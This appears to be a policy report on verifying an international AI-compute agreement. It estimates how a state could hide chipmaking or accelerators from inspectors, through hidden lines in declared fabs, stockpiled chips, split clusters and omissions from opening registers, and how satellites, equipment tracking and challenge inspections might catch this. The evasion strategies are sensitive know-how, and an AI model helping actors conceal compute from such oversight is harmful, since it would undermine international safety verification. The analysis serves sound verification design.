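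The satellite images showed that someone had built a fab, but identifying its operator took people on the ground. The Financial Times had identified the plant as Huawei's, but according to Tsai and Li, sources thought it was more likely SwaySure's.

Discovery was fairly quick. Builders broke ground in Guanlan in 2022, the trade association issued its warning about a year later, and the satellite images appeared in the press about three years after construction began. Officials in Washington may have known sooner, since they listed PXW in 2022. But nobody had hidden the buildings. The companies had names, addresses and state shareholders, and SiCarrier exhibited its machines at a trade fair in Shanghai.

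### Hidden owners, hidden products and hidden buildings

None of the reported plants is a fully secret fab. The companies are accused of hiding Huawei's role, which helps against export controls because those controls depend on who the buyer is. Hiding it would be of little use against a registry that covered every fab in the country, whoever owned it, because an inspector could count the wafers at PXW without knowing whether its managers take orders from Huawei.

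A declared fab with a hidden product would be more dangerous. A state could declare a plant as a maker of 28 nm power chips and run a small 7 nm line inside it. Patel and colleagues describe how, under export controls, a fab that claims to make mature chips can buy many of the same machines as an advanced one. The hidden line would have power, water, gases and staff facilities from the start, and satellite images would show no new building. A list of "advanced" fabs based on what their owners say would miss it. The draft treaty would cover it, because it applies to plants "potentially producing" AI chips, but inspectors would then have to visit dozens of ordinary chip factories.

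Research centres would be even better cover, since they have a reason to own one of each kind of chipmaking tool and to keep visitors out. Tsai and Li report that some of Huawei's research sites are so large that many analysts think they also do limited manufacturing. One phase of a complex in Dongguan is expected to cost $4.3 billion. The secret cluster would need only a thousand wafers a month, which is limited manufacturing by the industry's standards.

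A wholly secret fab would have to be built under a false description or underground, with its staff sworn to silence. It would be slower and more expensive than a hidden line in a known plant. If inspectors found it, the state could hardly claim it was an accounting error. A state would have good reason to build one only if inspectors were already searching the known plants thoroughly, which is roughly what happened in the nuclear case.

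### The record on undeclared nuclear sites

Baker found that the IAEA's older inspections missed secret nuclear plants, and these cases give some idea of how long discovery can take. The best-known ones came to light between one and nine years after work began, though the start dates are approximate.

| Site | Work began | Exposed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War, a defector and intrusive inspections |
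| Syria, reactor near Deir ez-Zor | About 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 | An exile opposition group |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence |
| North Korea, Yongbyon enrichment hall | 2009 | 2010 | North Korea showed it to visiting American scientists |

Inspectors made one important discovery of their own in 1992, when the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. American satellite images then revealed two suspected waste sites. When the IAEA demanded access, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

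Two of these cases resemble a hidden production line more than a hidden building. Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly but where they saw only the declared parts. North Korea installed its centrifuges in an existing building at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched places in the world, and outsiders learned what was inside only when North Korea let visitors in.

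Iraq's near success led governments to strengthen the system. Under an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that many states have signed, the IAEA receives more information and can visit undeclared locations much more easily. Baker finds no known major failure where this stronger system applies. This is weak evidence, though, because few attempts to cheat the system are known, and an undiscovered plant would not appear in the record. Iran, the state that worried inspectors most, has applied the protocol only for limited periods.

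Inspectors still rely on tips to know where to go. According to Baker, a national intelligence agency usually volunteers information, the IAEA compares it with its own, and inspectors then investigate the suspect site. The tips can be wrong, as American claims about Iraqi weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion largely were, so a government that accused China of running a secret fab would need to present evidence.

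For chips, how soon a secret site is discovered matters more than how many are eventually discovered. If a secret fab took three years to build and bring up to a reasonable yield, and then another year to make the dies for the cluster, outsiders would have about four years to find it. Three of the five nuclear sites came to light within that time. Five cases are too few to give a reliable probability, and China is harder to spy on than Syria. But a fab needs more suppliers and more skilled people than a small enrichment plant, and American agencies watch Chinese chipmaking closely.

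### Tracking the machines

*How to Catch a GPU* recommends tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Inspectors would compare the equipment makers' sales records with the declared machines to find any that are unaccounted for. This could work well for lithography, because only ASML and the Japanese company Nikon have sold immersion machines in large numbers.

The method's first weakness is the stock of machines already in China. Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can take delivery at a warehouse and later move a machine into any fab. If a minimal hidden line cost $1 billion, that would be less than a seventh of what SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei's network spent on machines in 2024 alone. Inspectors would therefore have to find the machines delivered before the agreement, and an owner could claim to have scrapped some or stripped them for parts.

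Servicing offers a second chance to find the machines in a secret fab. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought that a complete American ban on sales and servicing, extended to foreign machines with American content, could leave China's existing fabs "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". At that time, a secret fab with foreign machines would have needed a steady supply of foreign parts. It could have ordered them through a declared fab, though, and a company with 30 etching machines would attract little attention by buying parts for 31. Foreign engineers who visit a fab are a better source of evidence than parts orders, since they might notice that a machine had moved. But the American controls that slow China's chipmaking also forbid US citizens and residents to service equipment at restricted fabs, which has removed some of the people most likely to spot a hidden line.

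Chinese machines are the larger problem, because no foreign company has a record of them. SiCarrier, which began as a Huawei laboratory, showed about 30 tools in Shanghai in March 2025, including machines for etching, deposition and testing. Patel and colleagues expect the Shanghai company AMEC to take most of the market for some common kinds of etching if American suppliers leave it. They also report that Chinese fabs often install a domestic machine next to a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that the foreign machine's data and settings can be used to improve the domestic one. According to Tsai and Li, one SwaySure fab reportedly uses only SiCarrier's tools, but a memory fab also needs lithography, and none of the SiCarrier tools that TrendForce mentions is a lithography machine.

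China is furthest behind in lithography. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to SiCarrier. That December, Reuters described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that filled most of a factory floor. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. For now, a secret fab would therefore probably need at least one foreign lithography machine, as SMIC's declared fabs do, even if all its other tools were Chinese.

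The prototype also shows that a project like this can be kept from the public. According to Reuters, the team finished it in early 2025, and at least one engineer worked under a false name. The public learned about it most of a year later, although intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

Once a Chinese immersion machine goes into volume production, an agreement would have to cover the factories that make lithography machines as well as the fabs that use them. Inspectors should be able to count the machines, since such a factory might ship a few dozen a year. They could also count the lenses and lasers, which come from a few specialised suppliers. But these inspections would open another sensitive industry to foreigners, and they would have to start before the first machines left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes a presumption against transferring chipmaking equipment outside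 the agreement's controls, but this would not address a machine that China made and installed at home without declaring it.

### Satellites and challenge inspections

Satellites are good at finding new construction. Images of Guanlan from 2022 and April 2025, which heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* credits to the commercial operator Planet Labs, show a huge complex where there had been none. An analyst could compare images across China in the same way, looking for large halls with gas tanks, cooling equipment and a new substation, but would also find many battery, display and drug factories. The search would miss a production line in an old building. A state could also disguise a new building, as Syria did when it put an ordinary-looking shell around a reactor.

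Satellites therefore work best when inspectors can also go inside suspect buildings. In a challenge inspection, one party names a suspect site and the other has to let inspectors in at short notice. The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA a similar power, usually with 24 hours' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for full challenge inspections, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Governments may have feared that a mistaken accusation would embarrass them or provoke an accusation in return.

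Short notice matters less at a fab than at most suspect sites. Workers could carry wafers out overnight, but not a lithography machine, let alone a hundred tools. Even after a week's warning, much of the evidence would remain, especially if satellites monitored the gates in the meantime. The main question is whether the building contains any immersion lithography machine that is not on the declared list. An inspector could check this quickly without access to recipes, and the host could cover everything else.

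A longer delay could give a state time to remove the evidence. After Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, Syria cleared the site and put up a new building. Inspectors first visited in June 2008, and the best evidence they found was a few particles of uranium. An empty cleanroom would prove even less, because the owner could say it had once made power chips. An agreement would therefore need to set a firm deadline for access and treat a missed deadline as a violation in itself.

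## How much hidden production would matter, and what could be done about it?

How quickly inspectors must find a hidden fab, or a shortfall at a declared one, depends on what a state could do with the missing accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. One percent of that is about 8,800, and 10% is about 88,000. The secret cluster described earlier would have 128,000.

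### What each share could train

The size of a training run is usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that the accelerators carry out. An H100 can do up to 1,979 trillion a second at 8-bit precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that a training run achieves half the peak rate. Over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, one H100 would then do:

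0.5 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.1 × 10²² FLOP

Multiplying by 8,800 gives 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. The cluster limit follows from the ban, because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*.

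| Hidden accelerators | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement's limit | 16 | 5 × 10²³ | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1% of 2026 output | 8,800 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 32 hours | 3.6 years |
| 10% of 2026 output | 88,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3 hours | 4.4 months |
| The secret cluster | 128,000 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2 hours | 3 months |

For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 1% cluster could repeat that run in four days.

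Ascend chips would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. If a hidden cluster achieved a quarter of its peak rate instead of half, all the times would double. A cluster built from 1% of output would still break the 10²⁴ limit within three days, but one built from 10% of output would take almost nine months to reach 10²⁷.

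A state might not need to train a model from scratch, because developers have published the weights of many strong models and a hidden cluster could train one of those further. The draft agreement would limit such further training to 10²³ FLOP, which 8,800 H100-equivalents would exceed in just over three hours. If a dangerous model already existed, the cluster could run copies of it without any further training.

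### Finding the data centre

The accelerators also need a building, electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. A data centre of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it has cooling towers or large chillers that normally serve much bigger buildings. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

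By this measure, 1% of Huawei's output would fall just below the detectable size, and 10% would be far above it if the state kept it all in one place. But the 10,000 threshold comes from a single open-source classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also accept that a state might manage to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 if it tried.

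Splitting the cluster across many sites would make it easier for the state to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it feasible for a state to hide many separate sites of 5,000 AI chips each and train one model across them, although slower connections between the sites would reduce performance somewhat. If each chip were equivalent to an H100, 10% of output would fill 18 such sites. Because sites of this size could be hidden, the survey recommends tracking chips from production onwards instead of searching for data centres.

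Searching will also get harder as accelerators do more work per watt. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 1.6 for chips. After three years, a 10-megawatt site would hold 24,000 H100-equivalents at the slower rate and 41,000 at the faster one. Hidden Ascends may gain efficiency more slowly, because Huawei expects to improve them mostly by putting more silicon in each package, which usually draws more power.

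### How soon an agreement would need to notice

A state that diverted 1% of Huawei's 2026 output would gain about 24 H100-equivalents a day. It would pass the limit of 16 on the first day and reach 10,000 in 14 months. If it diverted 10%, it would reach 10,000 in six weeks.

If each accelerator started work as soon as it was finished, the total computing done would grow with the square of the time. Suppose the state diverts *r* H100-equivalents a year, and each does *k* FLOP a year. After *T* years it has *rT* of them. On average they have run for half that time, so they have done:

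total FLOP = ½ × *k* × *r* × *T*²

With *k* at 3.1 × 10²², a 1% diversion would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 31 days and a 10% diversion in 10 days. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take 2.7 years at 1% and 10 months at 10%. Diverting ten times as much shortens the time by only about two thirds, so a patient state has good reason to keep the diverted share small.

The draft agreement would have each party update its register of chip clusters every 90 days. That is too slow to stop a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, even with a 1% diversion. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, checks every six months would probably be enough for a 10% diversion. The IAEA similarly bases its detection deadlines on how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium. Finding the diversion at the fab would give inspectors extra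 time, because a wafer takes several months to become a working accelerator.

A state could also store the accelerators until it had enough for a quick run. Stored accelerators use no power and give off no heat, so satellites could not detect them. After three years at 10%, the state would have 264,000 H100-equivalents and could do 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks. Once it switched them on, other governments would have only those six weeks to find the site, agree on a response and carry it out.

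Accelerators age, which limits the value of storing them. The draft agreement's commentary puts their usual life at a few years. If they last four years in use, the stock built up by a steady 1% diversion levels off at about 35,000 H100-equivalents, because by then each new accelerator replaces one that has failed. But companies often retire accelerators because newer ones are cheaper to run. A secret project might keep its old ones until they broke, since an old accelerator still does as many operations a second as it did when new.

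Better algorithms would make chips that are already hidden more useful. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 8,800 hidden H100-equivalents could do in two years what would take 79,000 today. The draft would restrict AI research partly for this reason. If the restrictions failed, a diversion too small to matter in the first year could become serious even if no more chips were diverted.

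### If other countries stop, slow down or carry on

If everyone else could go on training freely, 88,000 hidden H100-equivalents would matter little, because they would add only 0.4% to the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026. A company with a million H100-equivalents could do in about five weeks what the hidden ones did in a year. A state would therefore gain very little from cheating, unless it wanted to do something that the rules forbade everyone else to do.

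Hidden accelerators would matter much more if all large training stopped. Millions of accelerators would still exist, but under the draft agreement their owners could use them only to run approved models and do small training runs. A state with 8,800 hidden accelerators could then do training that nobody else was doing. The draft argues against tracking only new chips on the grounds that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. That is right for a freeze, but less convincing if other countries are still doing large training runs.

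The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends something in between. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing the improvement of algorithms while computing power keeps growing. A hidden cluster of fixed size would therefore fall further behind every year. One participant in the online discussion of the scenario preferred instead to restrict the supply of computing power heavily and let algorithms keep improving, though more slowly. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This approach would also make hidden accelerators more useful, because each published improvement would help the secret project too. Another participant worried that the American and Chinese governments could probably both run covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders.

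An agreement that capped production would leave fabs with idle capacity. ChinaTalk counts Chinese accelerators equivalent to 904,000 H100s. Replacing them over four years would take 226,000 H100-equivalents a year, about a quarter of Huawei's expected output in 2026. If a cap held Huawei to that number, 1% of declared output would be only 2,260. But the plants could still make another 654,000, and secretly using a tenth of that spare capacity would produce 65,000. Inspectors would do better to measure hidden production against what the plants could make, because percentages of declared output would badly understate the risk.

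### The opening balance

Production monitoring can't detect accelerators made before it starts. The draft agreement would give each party 120 days to find its clusters and submit a first register. Everything a state left out of that register would be available to it immediately, rather than accumulating month by month.

The higher published estimates imply that Huawei will have made about 1.6 million H100-equivalents from 2024 to 2026, if most of the 2024 output is counted as 910Bs. Leaving 5% of them out of the register would hide 80,000, almost as many as diverting 10% of output for a year. Outsiders could hardly detect this from their own estimates, because the low figures for 2024 and 2025, combined with McGuire's million units for 2026, give a total only about half as large.

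The opening stock includes unpackaged dies and smuggled Nvidia products as well as finished accelerators. The 600,000 or more unpackaged SMIC dies left over from 2025 could become about 240,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, if their owner had 2.4 million suitable memory stacks. The draft puts the number of H100s smuggled into China at between 100,000 and a million.

Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to set an upper limit. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips made worldwide to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. This is a useful start, but a negotiator would want a much tighter figure, because a million H100-equivalents could do 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, thirty times the highest training limit above.

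Foreign sales records could set an upper limit on production of Huawei's older accelerators, the Ascend 910B and 910C. In both, each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supports slightly less than a tenth of an H100-equivalent. The 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought before the 2024 controls were therefore enough for at most about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, however Huawei divided them between the two products. Beijing can't alter these records because Samsung and other foreign sellers hold them. The limit doesn't cover smuggled stacks or accelerators without HBM.

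For everything else, inspectors would need Chinese records. They could ask fabs for old wafer histories and test maps, packagers for records of substrate deliveries, and Huawei and server makers for several years of sales records. The draft agreement expects even secret government programmes to have obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is more likely for Nvidia chips than for Ascends, which Huawei could deliver to a ministry without an invoice.

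If accelerator dies have batch and wafer numbers stored in their fuses, inspectors could also read those numbers from registered accelerators and look for gaps. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from serial numbers in a similar way. An Ascend 950 wafer should have about 50 good dies at a 35% yield, so a wafer with none in the register would need explaining. A state could hold back whole batches and claim they were phone wafers. Inspectors could then buy used phones from the period and check whether any of their processors came from those batches.

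The IAEA had to check an opening balance of this kind in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 after secretly building six nuclear weapons and taking them apart. Inspectors went through years of operating records from its enrichment plants to check how much uranium it had produced. South Africa had decided to give up the weapons and cooperated with the inspectors, so North Korea's first declaration, which the IAEA's samples contradicted, is a better guide to what a reluctant state might do.

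The draft agreement offers a sensible order for the work. An appendix sets registration dates by cluster size, so that owners must register a cluster before it could finish a banned run:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last date doesn't fit the 120 days in the treaty text, so negotiators would have to choose between them. The draft also suggests that governments buy chips from their owners, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to monitored sites. These payments could bring in accelerators that companies and smugglers hadn't declared, but not a stock that the government itself was hiding.

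### When monitoring falls short

Article VI of the draft halts production at unmonitored plants, which gives a government a strong reason to let inspectors in. Inspectors can also check that a line has stopped more easily than they can check its yield. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt as the fallback that makes the whole system workable, because so few plants in the world make the key parts.

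A halt would be expensive for China. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT. If all 1.5 million Ascends sold for that much, a halt would cost Huawei about $2.5 billion a month. If only Ascend production stopped, inspectors would still have to tell accelerator wafers from phone wafers, but stopping all production would shut down much of China's phone industry. Restarting could also be difficult, because the agreement's technical body would have to declare the monitoring acceptable and the United States could veto its decision. Beijing would see a risk of Washington keeping a plant closed for commercial reasons. A halt also wouldn't stop production at a plant that nobody has found.

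The same article would allow a cap on the total number of AI chips made each year, set high enough to cover replacements and modest growth. With fewer accelerators in the world, a state that left the agreement would need longer to catch up on forbidden training. Dividing the total would be hard. If both countries cut output by the same percentage, Nvidia would keep its 26-to-1 advantage over Huawei, but if each could make only what Huawei makes now, Nvidia would have to cut its output by 96%. Either country could block a cap, since the council that sets it would decide by consensus.

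Banning all new accelerators would simplify the evidence, because any new accelerator would be a violation and inspectors wouldn't have to argue about yields or how many dies a packaging plant had lost. The draft agreement would let production continue because of the benefits, but it discusses a ban as an alternative if monitoring and the prevention of smuggling prove infeasible. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they were making only other chips. The ban would also affect countries unequally, since the United States would start with far more accelerators than China and would keep that lead until they wore out. Scrapping the existing accelerators and dismantling the supply chain would go further, and the draft suggests that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. But a state that had kept even a small hidden stock would then have a larger advantage than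 under any of the other arrangements.

Monitoring looks cheap compared with a ban. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that regulation like that in *AI 2040* might raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of computing falls by about 30% a year. If both figures are right, falling prices would offset a 3% increase in about a month. The guess is rough, though, and doesn't account for the secrets that inspections might expose.

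The remaining option is to accept that some accelerators will go missing and agree on how many would be too many. The IAEA does this for plutonium, with a threshold of 8 kilograms. A margin of 10,000 H100-equivalents would roughly match what satellites can find, and would spare honest producers an accusation over every lost tray. But a cheat could learn from a published margin how much it can take. Whether that is acceptable depends on the training limit. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would need more than three years to do 10²⁷ FLOP, which leaves time to find them, but they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. An agreement with the lower limit would need a much smaller margin, and no check on production described so far is accurate enough to enforce one.

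A fixed margin also gets harder to verify as output grows. A margin of 10,000 is about 1.1% of Huawei's expected output in 2026, but less than 0.1% of its 2030 output in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. If a cap held output to the 226,000 a year in the earlier example, the same margin would be over 4%, which inspectors might be able to measure.
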